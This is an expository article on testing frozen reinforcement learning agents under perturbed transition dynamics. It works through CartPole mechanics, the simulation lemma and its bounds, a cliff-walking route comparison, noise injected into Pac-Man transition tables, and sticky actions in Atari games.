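# Testing reinforcement learning agents by perturbing their transition dynamics

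## What a transition model is and what it means to perturb it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Much of this learning happens in simulators, and a simulator normally follows one fixed set of rules throughout training. A high score therefore shows that the agent acts well under those rules, but it may not act well under any others. To check, testers take a trained agent, stop its learning, change how the environment behaves (for example, by adding a gust of wind, a heavier limb or a slower motor) and measure how far its score falls. This change is called a perturbation of the transition dynamics.

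### A cart, a pole and the terms for them

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the usual vocabulary in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their 2018 textbook. At each discrete time step, the agent receives the state of the environment and selects an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and is in a new state. In one of their examples, the agent must push a cart along a track so that a pole hinged to the cart does not fall.

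Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a documentation page from a public library of test environments, specifies a common version of the task. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and earns a reward of +1. An attempt, or episode, ends when the pole leans more than 12° from upright, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. Each episode starts with all four numbers set to random values between −0.05 and 0.05.

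A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where π(a|s) is the probability that it selects action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so a policy that never drops the pole has a return of 500. Many algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps after the first one by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting can make a failure look smaller in a test. If the pole falls after 100 steps, the undiscounted return drops from 500 to 100, a loss of 80%, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted return drops from about 99.3 to 63.4, a loss of 36%.

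That leaves the transition model, P(s′|s,a): the probability that the next state is s′ when the environment executes action a in state s. It depends on nothing earlier than s and a, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still makes a difference. For the cart, the program works out the next state from mechanics. Let F be the push (+10 or −10), m = 0.1 the mass of the pole, M = 1.1 the mass of cart and pole together, l = 0.5 half the pole's length, g = 9.8 the pull of gravity, θ the pole's angle and ω its angular velocity. Then

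u = (F + m l ω² sin θ) / M

angular acceleration of the pole: α = (g sin θ − u cos θ) / (l (4/3 − m cos² θ / M))

acceleration of the cart: u − m l α cos θ / M

The program multiplies each acceleration by the step length, 0.02 seconds, and adds the result to the matching velocity. For example, a cart might start at rest in the middle of the track, with the pole motionless and leaning 0.05 radians (about 3°) to the right. A push to the right gives the cart a velocity of 0.194 and the pole an angular velocity of −0.276, so the pole starts to swing back towards upright. Position and angle don't change in this step because the program updates them with the old velocities, which are zero. The program uses no randomness here, so P assigns probability 1 to this next state whenever the agent pushes right from that starting state.

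### Dependence on one set of rules

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, describe simulators as deterministic programs whose only source of noise is a random seed. They argue that if the seed is fixed and there is enough data, the learner eventually sees all the noise, and memorisation is inevitable. The simplest case is the standard Atari simulator. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, point out that it started each game in the same state, and that state and action determined everything after that. An agent could therefore reach a high score by replaying one good sequence of button presses, without responding to what was on the screen.

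The cart is safe from that particular failure, since its random start means that a list of pushes which saves a pole leaning left will topple one leaning right. The agent has to respond to the state. But the random start leaves the physics alone, and a policy that responds to the state can still fit one physics only. The reason lies in what makes an action good. The value of a state under a policy, v(s), is the return that the agent can expect from there on, and Sutton and Barto show that it satisfies

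v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [r + γ v(s′)]

where r is the reward for the step. P stands inside the sum, so a push is worth only what the states it leads to are worth. Training settles on actions that score well under the training P and stores the result, a mapping from states to actions. Change P and the mapping stays as it was. This need not do any harm. "Push towards the side the pole leans to" is decent advice for poles of many lengths, and the agent may have learned something like it, or it may have learned something narrower that happens to work at one length. The training score cannot separate the two.

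*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) warns that a robot policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's modelling errors and corner cases, in which case its high score partly reflects those errors. Altered dynamics can also lead an agent into states it never encountered in training, as *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) notes, and the agent then has no experience of those states to guide its choices.

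### Where a test can intervene

A tester can interfere with the loop between agent and environment at several points, and papers on robust reinforcement learning group these points in similar ways. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test tasks, distinguishes disruptions to what the agent observes, to the action it sends, and to the environment itself.

If a faulty sensor reads 2° when the pole leans 1°, the agent may push the wrong way, but the pole still falls by the same mechanics because only the agent's perception has changed. Similarly, if the agent chooses to push right and the motor pushes left, the cart responds to the leftward push as it always would. Noise in the reward signal can mislead an agent that is still learning, but a trained policy does not use rewards to choose actions, so the noise would change only its score, not how the cart moves.

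A change in transitions has a simple mark, which Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library of robust algorithms and tests, put into their definition: the environment responds differently "under the same state and executed action". Hold the true state fixed, hold the executed push fixed, and look at where the system goes. For the cart at rest with its pole leaning 0.05 radians to the right, and a push of 10 to the right, the equations above give these next velocities:

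| Environment | Cart velocity | Pole's angular velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.194 | −0.276 |
| Pole twice as long, same mass | 0.194 | −0.138 |
| Gust adds 1 unit of force to the right | 0.214 | −0.306 |
| Gust adds 1 unit of force to the left | 0.175 | −0.247 |

The unaltered row shows the nominal environment, and the others show perturbed environments. If the gust is equally likely to blow left or right, the new model P′ assigns probability ½ to the next state in each of the last two rows and 0 to the nominal next state.

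The border between actions and transitions is less firm than this makes it look. A gust of 1 unit to the right has exactly the effect of a motor that pushes with 11 units where the agent ordered 10. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, draw on this likeness when they relate altered actions to the abrupt forces that robots meet. Sutton and Barto, for their part, count a robot's motors and linkages as environment, on the rule that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it. If one accepts that boundary, a fault between choice and execution becomes part of the transition model over chosen actions:

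P′(s′|s,a) = Σ_b A(b|s,a) P(s′|s,b)

where A(b|s,a) is the chance that the environment executes b when the agent chose a. (Sticky actions, where the environment sometimes repeats the previous action, fit the same formula once the state includes that previous action.) The reverse does not hold. No push of any strength produces the row for the longer pole, since only a push of 10 gives the nominal cart a velocity of 0.194, and that push turns the nominal pole twice as fast. So a test that only tampers with actions covers some changes in dynamics and misses others.

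### Three ways of drawing the change

A tester who has chosen wind as the perturbation must also decide how often to sample its direction. Suppose the wind has a strength of 1 unit and blows left or right with equal probability. With per-step noise, the direction is sampled again at every step. If it is sampled only once, at the start of the episode, the wind behaves like a parameter shift, a change in a physical quantity such as mass or friction that lasts the whole episode. Both kinds of wind have the same distribution at any single step, but over 100 steps the per-step pushes mostly cancel, leaving a net push with a standard deviation of 10 units, while the constant wind adds up to 100 units in one direction.

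Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the per-episode case as a family of environments indexed by a context c, which by definition stays fixed within an episode. The tester draws c, runs the episode under the model P_c, and averages the returns over many draws. If c sets a steady wind, a policy with memory can infer the wind from recent transitions and compensate for it, even though the policy's parameters no longer change. It can't predict the next gust when the wind is redrawn independently at each step, because past gusts then carry no information about future ones.

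In the third way, an adversary picks the disturbance that harms the agent most. When the pole leans right, it chooses the gust to the left, which weakens the push that would keep the pole up. Without limits, the adversary could make the task impossible, so the tester states an uncertainty set, the collection of transition models from which the adversary may choose. The agent's score is then its worst case over that set. The adversary can choose at every step or once per episode. How often the disturbance changes is a separate decision from who picks it, and a description of a test has to give both. Chen and colleagues go further and specify each perturbation by where it enters, what quantity it alters, how the value arises, how large it is, when it changes and which random seed produced it.

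### The basic test

J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under transition model P. The tester freezes π, replaces P with P′, and compares J(π, P′) with J(π, P). The rules for rewards, starting states and observations stay the same, so any difference in expected return comes from the dynamics. Since J is an average over random episodes, the tester estimates it by running many episodes.

Freezing the agent makes this a test of its policy. If the agent kept learning under P′, the score would partly measure how fast it learns.

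Even in this simple form, the size of the drop means little without the two returns it came from. A steady wind of 12 units would overpower a motor of 10, and the cart would leave the track whatever the agent did, so we could learn nothing about overfitting from a collapse there. A bad policy can also show almost no drop. One that always pushes right topples the pole within about ten steps, with or without gusts. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about the difference between training and test scores, which is likely to be zero for a random policy.

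### Three claims that need different evidence

When an agent's performance drops only slightly under perturbation, people conclude that the policy tolerates disturbances, that it generalises, or that it will work on hardware. These conclusions are easy to confuse because people cite the same number for each.

The claim about disturbances concerns robustness, which is how well a frozen policy keeps its return over a stated set of perturbations. The basic test measures robustness directly, but its result applies only to that set. A policy that keeps a cart's pole upright in gusts of 1 unit may still fail in gusts of 5 units or with a longer pole.

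Generalisation is good performance in environments that differ from those used in training, such as new levels, layouts or physics. Under a broad definition, any test under altered dynamics is a test of generalisation. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats noise at test time as a domain shift for a policy trained without noise, and Kirk and colleagues class robust reinforcement learning as a sub-problem of generalisation. But an unqualified claim that an agent generalises means more than that it performs steadily under noise. Evidence for the claim requires a stated set of environments, split into those used for training and those held out, and a good score on the held-out ones. For the cart, that might mean training on some pole lengths and testing on others, though the result would apply only to changes in pole length. Kirk and colleagues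 doubt that anyone can improve generalisation in all settings, since a gain in some could be a loss in others.

The claim about hardware concerns the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and on the physical system. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap, |J_sim − J_real|, and distinguish it from the "reality gap" between the two environments. They argue that no simulator copies reality exactly, but a policy can still transfer if it is robust to the differences. This is why perturbation tests seem relevant to hardware. If the real transition model lay inside the uncertainty set, and the real sensors and rewards matched the simulated ones, the policy's expected score on the physical system would be at least its worst score over the set. The hope that the real system falls within the simulated range also motivates dynamics randomisation,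 which is training in a simulator whose physical parameters vary from episode to episode.

Results from a simulator are evidence about a real machine only if the tested set of transition models contains the machine's dynamics, and a simulator cannot confirm that it does. The track in Gymnasium's cart-pole environment is frictionless, and varying the length of the pole will never introduce friction, a flexing joint or a battery whose voltage sags under load. Aljalbout and colleagues list flexing parts and battery behaviour among the effects that simulators commonly leave out. Adding random noise does not solve this, because in their account, simulators that include random effects tend to use simple Gaussian noise, while real disturbances are correlated in space and time. Evidence about hardware therefore has to include measurements on hardware, either of the policy itself or of the machine's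 dynamics in enough detail to show that the tested set contains them.

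## How much transition noise can lower a fixed policy's return

The basic test measures the drop from J(π, P) to J(π, P′) by running episodes. A standard theorem in reinforcement learning theory bounds this drop without running episodes, based on how close P′ is to P. But even at a noise level of 1%, the bound can be so loose that almost any drop is consistent with it, because it doesn't depend on where the noise sends the agent.

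### Distance between two transition models

Suppose that a step on a grid always leads to the next cell in the nominal environment, while in the perturbed one the agent slips somewhere else 1 time in 100. The usual measure of such a change is the total variation distance. Take any set B of next states, compare the probabilities that the two models assign to it, and look for the set where they differ most. For one state s and one action a,

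TV(s,a) = max over B of |P(B|s,a) − P′(B|s,a)| = ½ Σₛ′ |P(s′|s,a) − P′(s′|s,a)|

The distance is the share of the probability that the perturbation moves. The slip moves 0.01 from the intended cell to other cells, so its distance is 0.01. The distance ranges from 0, for identical models, to 1, for models that never lead to the same next state. Many papers omit the ½ and use the sum itself, the L1 distance, so their formulas have a 2 in the denominator, as in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026).

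### The simulation lemma

The theorem goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Their algorithm builds a model of its environment from experience, and they use the theorem to determine when the model is accurate enough for planning. In their version, the error allowed in each transition probability is inversely proportional to the square of the number of states. The version below measures error in total variation, and its bound does not depend on the number of states.

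Assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, the rewards are the same in both environments, and the total variation distance between P and P′ is at most ε for every state and action. Let V and V′ be the values of the same policy π under P and P′. Both values lie between 0 and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Let D be the largest gap |V(s) − V′(s)| over all states.

Write P_π(s′|s) for the probability of the next state once we average over the policy's actions. Averaging cannot increase the distance, so P_π and P′_π are also at most ε apart. Now subtract the value equation for V′ from the one for V. The rewards cancel:

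V(s) − V′(s) = γ Σₛ′ P_π(s′|s) V(s′) − γ Σₛ′ P′_π(s′|s) V′(s′)

Add and subtract γ Σₛ′ P′_π(s′|s) V(s′), and regroup:

V(s) − V′(s) = γ Σₛ′ P′_π(s′|s) [V(s′) − V′(s′)] + γ Σₛ′ [P_π(s′|s) − P′_π(s′|s)] V(s′)

The sum with V − V′ in it is an average of gaps, so its size is at most D. The other sum is the immediate effect of the noise. The noise moves at most a share ε of the probability, and the worst it can do is move that share from a state worth 1/(1 − γ) to a state worth 0, at a cost of ε/(1 − γ). Therefore

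D ≤ γD + γε/(1 − γ), and so D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

The gap between J(π, P) and J(π, P′) is an average of gaps over starting states, so the same limit applies to it.

If γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, and the largest possible return is 100. The lemma therefore allows an agent that scores 100 in the nominal environment to score anywhere from 1 to 100 in the perturbed one.

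### Why the bound is so loose

Part of the slack is in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to the recursion, which charges the policy for a fresh share ε of misplaced probability at every step. At 1% noise the charges add up to 200% of the probability after 200 steps, although there is only 100% to misplace. They track the share that the two environments still have in common after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε)^t, or 13% after 200 steps. This gives

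D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

or 49.7 for the same numbers. (For much weaker noise the two formulas nearly agree: at ε = 0.0001 they give 0.99 and 0.98.)

The bound of 49.7 can't be tightened without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. The agent starts in a state where it earns 1 at every step forever. With probability ε per step, the noise moves it to a second state, where it earns nothing and which it can never leave. In this case, 1% noise roughly halves the return. If the agent can leave the second state after one step, the return falls only from 100 to 99.0. If it can't leave but still earns 1 at every step, the return stays at 100. The total variation distance is 0.01 in all three cases.

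An exact formula for the loss has to include the destination. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, give one for learned simulators. When only the transitions differ, it becomes

J(π, P) − J(π, P′) = γ/(1 − γ) × average of [Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − Σₛ′ P′(s′|s,a) V(s′)]

Here V is the value in the nominal environment, and the average is over the states and actions visited under the policy in the perturbed environment, with later steps discounted. In the pit example, the agent spends about half of its discounted time in the rewarding state, where each step has a 1% risk of losing 100. The average is therefore about 0.5, and multiplying it by 99 gives the loss of 49.7.

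Other bounds keep some of this information. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages total variation over the states that the policy visits, so noise in states it never visits does not affect the bound. *Model approximation* instead uses the largest change, over all states, in the expected value of the next state. For the puddle, this bound is 0.99 and the true loss is 0.98. Computing it requires the value function, and a tester who knows that function well enough could instead run the episodes and measure the loss directly.

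In simulators without randomness, total variation can't distinguish small changes to the next state from large ones. The steady gust that changed the cart's next velocity from 0.194 to 0.214 puts all the probability on a different next state, so the total variation distance is 1, just as it would be if the gust threw the cart off the track. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a bound from the distance between the two next states, which holds if γL_f(1 + L_π) < 1. L_f limits how much the next state can change per unit of change in the current state or action, and L_π limits how much the policy's action can change per unit of change in the state. A cart that starts 1 cm further to the right is still 1 cm further to the right after the same push, so L_f is at least 1. With γ = 0.99, L_π must then be about 0.01 or less, and a policy that reacts so little to the state can't balance a pole.

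### Two routes past a cliff

A small example adapted from Cliff Walking, a grid in Sutton and Barto's textbook, helps show the role of the destination. The textbook's drawing labels one path "optimal" and another "safer". In this version, a 10-step route runs along the edge of a cliff, and a 16-step route stays away from it. Each step subtracts 1 from the return, reaching the goal adds 100, and a fall subtracts 100 and ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted. One policy always takes the short route, and another always takes the long one.

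In the nominal environment nobody falls, and the returns are 100 − 10 = 90 and 100 − 16 = 84. The perturbation is a probability q of falling at each step along the edge. The agent on the short route arrives with probability (1 − q)^10. It takes its first step for certain, its second with probability 1 − q, and so on, so the expected number of steps is

N = 1 + (1 − q) + … + (1 − q)^9 = [1 − (1 − q)^10] / q

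and its expected return is

J_short = 100 (1 − q)^10 − 100 [1 − (1 − q)^10] − N

At q = 0.01, for example, the agent arrives with probability 0.904 and takes 9.56 steps on average, so its expected return is 90.4 − 9.6 − 9.6, or about 71.

| Fall probability per edge step | Chance of arriving by the short route | Expected steps | Return, short route | Return, long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 90 | 84 |
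| 0.003 | 97.0% | 9.87 | 84.2 | 84 |
| 0.01 | 90.4% | 9.56 | 71.3 | 84 |
| 0.05 | 59.9% | 8.03 | 11.7 | 84 |

The lines cross at q ≈ 0.0031, and a simple estimate gives about the same value. A fall loses the 91 to 100 points the agent would still have earned and adds a penalty of 100, so it lowers the return by about 195.5 points on average. The short route has ten chances of a fall, which together lower its expected return by about 1,955q points. This cancels the route's 6-point advantage when q is about 0.3%.

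The long route still does better when it has as much noise as the short one. Suppose that at each of its 16 steps the agent stays where it is with probability q, so that the total variation distance is q at every step of both routes. At q = 0.01, the long route takes 16.16 steps on average and its return drops by 0.16, while the short route's return drops by 18.7, more than a hundred times as much. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024) uses a grid where the same contrast arises without choosing the noise separately for each route, because the agent can slip downward from any cell. With a slip probability of 0.1, an agent that passes the ten cells above the cliff gets across with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. A slip from the top row only moves the agent down one row, still clear of the cliff.

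The short route is the best policy in the nominal environment, so a learner that finds it has not made a mistake, memorised a sequence or exploited a bug. Slips can still lower the policy's return sharply, so a large drop under noise does not prove that training was bad, although a tester who sees only the score might think so. Sutton and Barto use their own grid to compare two learning algorithms, and the one that learned the optimal path sometimes fell off it during training because its exploratory moves were random.

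Which policy looks better can also depend on the noise level. At 0.1% the short route leads by 4 points, at 0.3% the two score about the same, and at 1% the long route leads by 13 points. Each result is correct for its own noise level, which is one reason papers plot scores over many levels.

The crossing point also depends on the rewards. In the cliff grid of *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023), a fall carries a penalty of 10 and returns the agent to the start. Under that rule, the short route in the example above stays ahead until q reaches about 3.3%, ten times the earlier figure, even though the chance of a slip is the same. In *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026) instead vary where slips are more likely. Ice raises the chance of slipping in six of the grid's 48 cells, all near the cliff. The short path is fairly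 safe in clear weather, but a detour is often better when there is ice.

None of this means that rankings usually flip. If a change in dynamics costs two policies the same amount, their order stays as it was, and only the difference between their losses matters. Ariq and Ahmad measured how often order survives when the second environment is a learned model with errors of its own. They trained 45 policies on each of two simulated locomotion tasks and ranked them in the model and in the original simulator. About 98% of the pairs came out in the same order on one task and about 90% on the other. On the latter, a walking task, the order flipped in 4.4% of pairs from the same training run and in 19.1% of pairs from runs with different random seeds. Policies from one run tend to visit similar states and so to suffer from similar errors. The two cliff routes share no dangerous step, so one can suffer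 while the other doesn't. (On the other task, though, policies from the same run did not share more of their error, so kinship is only a rough guide.)

### When noise changes nothing, or helps

Noise leaves the return unchanged if it affects only states that the policy never reaches, or if the new destinations are worth as much as the old ones, as with the twin state. More often, the loss is small because the policy compensates for the noise. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, trained agents to balance a cart and pole without disturbances and then applied forces to the frozen policies. A sudden, lasting force of up to 5 newtons on the cart left the return of one agent, trained with the common algorithm PPO, almost ideal. Forces at the top of the pole made the agents fail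 much sooner. The motor acts on the cart, so the agent can cancel a push there directly, but it can correct a tilt of the pole only by moving the cart underneath it.

However, a tester cannot identify the harmless states by watching only the nominal environment. A state that is extremely rare there can become common after a shift, as He, Liu and colleagues point out in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025), and a bad choice in such a state barely lowers the nominal score.

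Noise can also raise the return. Suppose an agent is in a cell where its policy makes it walk into a wall forever. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100 and the episode stops after 500 steps, so the agent's return is −500. Now suppose that at each step the agent has a 0.1 probability of sliding into a neighbouring cell, from which its policy reaches the goal in 5 steps. The slide takes 10 steps on average to happen, so the expected return is about 85. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) describes the same benefit for policies that always move to the neighbouring state with the lowest estimated cost. Because the estimates are imperfect, the agent can go round in circles, and some randomness in its choices helps it to escape. In *Evolutionary Stochastic Policy Distillation* (2020), adding a suitable amount of random noise to the actions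 of trained policies raised their success rate on simulated robot-arm tasks. The paper's explanation is that the noise compensates for a systematic bias in what the network has learned.

These gains came from noise in the actions, which cannot raise a policy's return above the nominal optimum. If the environment sometimes executes action b when the agent chose a, the effect is the same as running a different, partly random policy in the nominal environment. No policy, random or not, has a higher return there than the optimal one. So if scrambling the executed actions raises the score by more than chance would explain, the original policy was not optimal in the nominal environment. This inference fails for changes that no action could produce. For example, a tailwind that sometimes carries the agent two cells forward would raise the return of the long route above 84, however well the agent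 had learned to walk it.

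## Adding noise to a discrete environment: transition tables and executed actions

If an environment has a finite number of states and actions, a tester can write P out as a table and edit the numbers. This allows any change to the dynamics, such as a tailwind that carries the agent two cells forward. The tester can instead alter the action before the environment executes it, for example to simulate a fault that scrambles the agent's actions. This method covers fewer changes, but it works in environments far too large for a table, such as Atari games.

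### Editing the table

Each line of a transition table gives the probability of every possible next state for one state and one action. On a grid of 5 rows and 11 columns, for example, the line for "move right" in an open cell has a 1 for the cell to its right and a 0 for each of the other 54 cells.

To add slips, the tester moves a share q of the probability from the intended cell to other neighbours, such as q/2 to the cell above and q/2 to the cell below. The tester can choose where the slips lead separately for each cell, as in the grid where ice covers only six cells.

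Mixing with a uniform distribution needs no such decisions. If |S| is the number of states, the new entry is

P′(s′|s,a) = (1 − ε) P(s′|s,a) + ε/|S|

With probability ε, the environment ignores the action and moves the agent to a random cell anywhere on the grid. A tester can make this change to any transition table without knowing what the states represent, but its effect can be very different from that of a slip.

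If the cliff fills the bottom row of the 55-cell grid, the short route takes 10 steps along the row above the cliff, and the long route takes 16 steps by way of the top row. When the agent slips off the edge in 1% of the steps along it, the return is about 71 for the short route and 84 for the long one. With uniform mixing at ε = 0.01 instead of slips, a random jump from any cell ends in the cliff one time in five, so the detour no longer protects the agent, and its six extra steps add more chances of a jump. If the agent resumes the same kind of route from wherever it lands, the return is about 86 for the short route and 78 for the long one. Each perturbation moves at most 1% of the probability in any line of the table, but the policy with the higher return differs between the two.

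### Pac-Man with noise in every entry

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, added noise to whole transition tables for versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. They wrote these games themselves on small grids, starting from Berkeley's teaching code for Pac-Man, although they call them Atari games. Writing their own versions gave them access to the transition model, which the usual implementations don't expose.

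Their procedure starts by listing the states. A Pac-Man state records whether each cell of the board contains Pac-Man, a ghost, food, a wall or nothing. The program finds these states by following every sequence of moves that Pac-Man and the ghosts could make.

Once the list is complete, the program fills in the table. The pieces move independently, so it multiplies their probabilities. If Pac-Man is certain to move right and the only ghost moves up or right with probability 0.5 each, the line has two entries of 0.5 and zeros everywhere else.

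Then comes the noise. Before each game, the program draws a separate number δ for every entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It adds the noise and rescales the line so that it sums to 1:

P′(sⱼ|sᵢ,a) = (|S| pᵢⱼ + δᵢⱼ) / (|S| + Σⱼ δᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the original entry. Bono and colleagues report results for σ = 0.1, which they call low noise, and σ = 0.5, which they call high.

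About half of the draws are negative, and where the original entry is 0, a negative draw produces a negative probability. The paper gives no rule for handling these entries. (One of its diagrams labels the noise with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which would make only about 2% of the draws negative, but the experiments use a mean of 0.) The strength of the noise depends on the missing rule, so any estimate of it needs an assumption. The simplest is that the program replaces negative entries with 0 before it rescales.

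Take a game with 1,000 states and σ = 0.1. The two legal entries become 500 and 500 after multiplication by |S|, and noise of about 0.1 hardly changes them. Of the other 998 entries, about 499 receive a positive draw, with an average of 0.08, which adds up to about 40. The line now sums to 1,040, so the agent makes a legal transition 96.2% of the time and an otherwise impossible jump 3.8% of the time. In general, the share of jumps is close to

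0.399σ / (1 + 0.399σ)

because 0.399σ is the average of a normal draw after negative values become 0. The number of states cancels out, which is the purpose of the factor |S|. Without it, the same noise would add 40 to a line that sums to 1, and about 98% of all steps would be jumps.

Another possible rule is to drop the minus signs, which doubles the noise each line receives. The table compares the two rules, using 20-step games as an example.

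| Standard deviation σ | Jumps per step, negatives set to 0 | Games with a jump | Jumps per step, minus signs dropped | Games with a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 54% | 7.4% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 97% | 29% | 99.9% |

Even at the low setting, more than half of games contain at least one event that the rules of Pac-Man forbid, and at the high setting almost all of them do.

Each game uses a fresh table, but a new draw changes which jumps are possible and barely changes how often they happen, because a line has so many entries that the positive draws add up to nearly the same total each time. Averaged over draws, every illegal next state is equally likely. In play, the procedure is close to mixing in a uniform distribution at ε ≈ 0.04 or ε ≈ 0.17. Bono and colleagues use the noise to measure the distance between environments, and σ roughly determines the total variation distance.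 However, two perturbations at the same distance can have opposite effects, as the cliff routes show.

They used the tables to compare agents trained with and without the noise. Both kinds of agent scored lower at σ = 0.5 than at σ = 0.1, as expected from the number of jumps.

### Teleporting ghosts and the size of the table

MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* reported that the injected noise made the Pac-Man games unrealistic, with ghosts teleporting to other squares more often as the researchers added more noise. *Look Around!* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes a drawing in which the ghost and Pac-Man both land in the right-hand corners of the board in a single step. The state also records the food, so under the same formula a jump can restore eaten pellets or remove uneaten ones.

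A score under this noise measures whether the agent can carry on after a jump to an arbitrary position. This is hard for the agents in the main experiments, which were tabular. They store a separate value for every state and action, so they have learned nothing about states they never visited. No opponent or fault in the game could produce such a jump, so the score can't predict how the agent would handle a plausible change, such as a cleverer ghost.

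Bono and colleagues also made changes that fit the game's logic. The ordinary ghost picks any legal move with equal probability. Their "following" ghost picks the move that brings it closest to Pac-Man with probability p, and the other legal moves share the rest. With three legal moves and p = 0.6, the probabilities change from a third each to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a total variation distance of 0.27. This is a larger change than the high noise setting produces if negative entries become 0, but the ghost still walks from square to square. The name "following" can mislead at their other setting, p = 0.3, because a ghost with three legal moves then approaches Pac-Man slightly less often than a random ghost does.

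The other difficulty is size. A full table has |S| × |A| × |S| entries, where |A| is the number of actions. Bono's master's thesis, *On Structured Domain Generation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which led to the paper, gives this growth as the basic reason tabular methods handle only small state spaces. A board with 20 open cells, one ghost and 10 pellets has up to 20 × 20 × 2¹⁰ = 409,600 states. With four actions, its table has about 670 billion entries. Normally almost all of them are 0, and a program needs to store only the rest, at most four per line here. Adding noise to every entry replaces the zeros with small numbers that the program would also have to store.

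If the aim is only to produce jumps, the tester can run the ordinary game and, with probability ε at each step, load a state picked at random from a list. This takes less work because it needs the list of states but not the transition table.

### Altering the action

For an original Atari game, even the list is out of reach. The console has 128 bytes of working memory, which can hold 2¹⁰²⁴ different contents, a number with 309 digits. A tester can still control which joystick command reaches the game. This perturbs the transition model like any other fault between choice and execution. If b(a′|a) is the probability that the environment executes a′ when the agent chose a, then

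P′(s′|s,a) = Σₐ′ b(a′|a) P(s′|s,a′)

This perturbation is restricted because each new row of the table is a weighted average of rows that the nominal table already contains for the same state. If no action leads from s to s′, every term in the sum is 0, and s′ remains unreachable from s in one step at any noise level. Pac-Man can take a wrong turn, but it can't cross the board in one step, eaten pellets stay eaten, and the ghosts follow their usual rule. The total variation distance between the new row and the nominal row for the chosen action is at most 1 − b(a|a), the probability that the environment executes a different action. The distance is smaller where actions have the same result. For example, if "up" and "down" both run into a wall in a narrow corridor, swapping one for the other changes nothing.

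The simplest method is random action replacement, where the environment discards the agent's choice with probability ε and draws an action uniformly from all available actions. With four actions and ε = 0.1, a quarter of these draws match the agent's choice, so the executed action differs from the chosen one on 7.5% of steps.

Machado and colleagues, who compared ways of adding randomness to Atari games, count it as an advantage that random replacement matches the way many agents explore during training. But they object that it can interfere badly with a good policy. In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and can lose a life by hopping over the edge. Random replacement can force that hop at any moment, even when the agent has chosen a safe one.

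### Sticky actions

They recommend a less disruptive alternative. At each step, with probability ς (the stickiness), the environment repeats the last action it executed, and otherwise it executes the agent's new choice. They suggest ς = 0.25. They required that the executed action should depend only on the new choice and the previous executed action, that algorithms that don't exploit determinism should not lose performance, and that the method should need no changes inside the game emulator.

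When the agent switches to a new action, the old one continues for k more steps with probability

ς^k (1 − ς)

Machado and colleagues print this formula with the two probabilities swapped, which contradicts their statement that a stickiness of 0.25 gives a 25% chance of a late start. At ς = 0.25, the new action starts at once 75% of the time, one step late 18.75% of the time, and at least two steps late 6.25% of the time. The average delay is ς/(1 − ς), or a third of a step. Atari agents usually choose an action once every four or five frames, but the environment applies the stickiness at every frame, so a step here is one frame and the average delay is about 6 milliseconds at 60 frames per second. The chance that a new choice has no effect during a whole four-frame period is 0.25⁴, or 0.4%.

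In *Q\*bert*, an agent can release the joystick shortly before its character lands near the edge. The chance that the old command is still active three frames later is only 0.25³, or 1.6%. With a random delay of fixed length, the agent could not end the old command this way, since it would have to wait until the delay had passed.

Sticky actions also change what counts as the state. Suppose the agent stands in a certain cell and chooses "up". If the environment executed "right" at the step before, the agent moves right with probability 0.25, and if it executed "left", the agent moves left with that probability. The cell and the chosen action no longer determine the probabilities of the next cell, as a transition model requires. The remedy is to count the previous executed action, c, as part of the state:

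P′((s′,b) | (s,c), a) = P(s′|s,b) × [(1 − ς)·1(b = a) + ς·1(b = c)]

Here b is the action the environment executes now, and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The frozen policy usually does not receive c as an input, but it may be able to infer c from recent frames.

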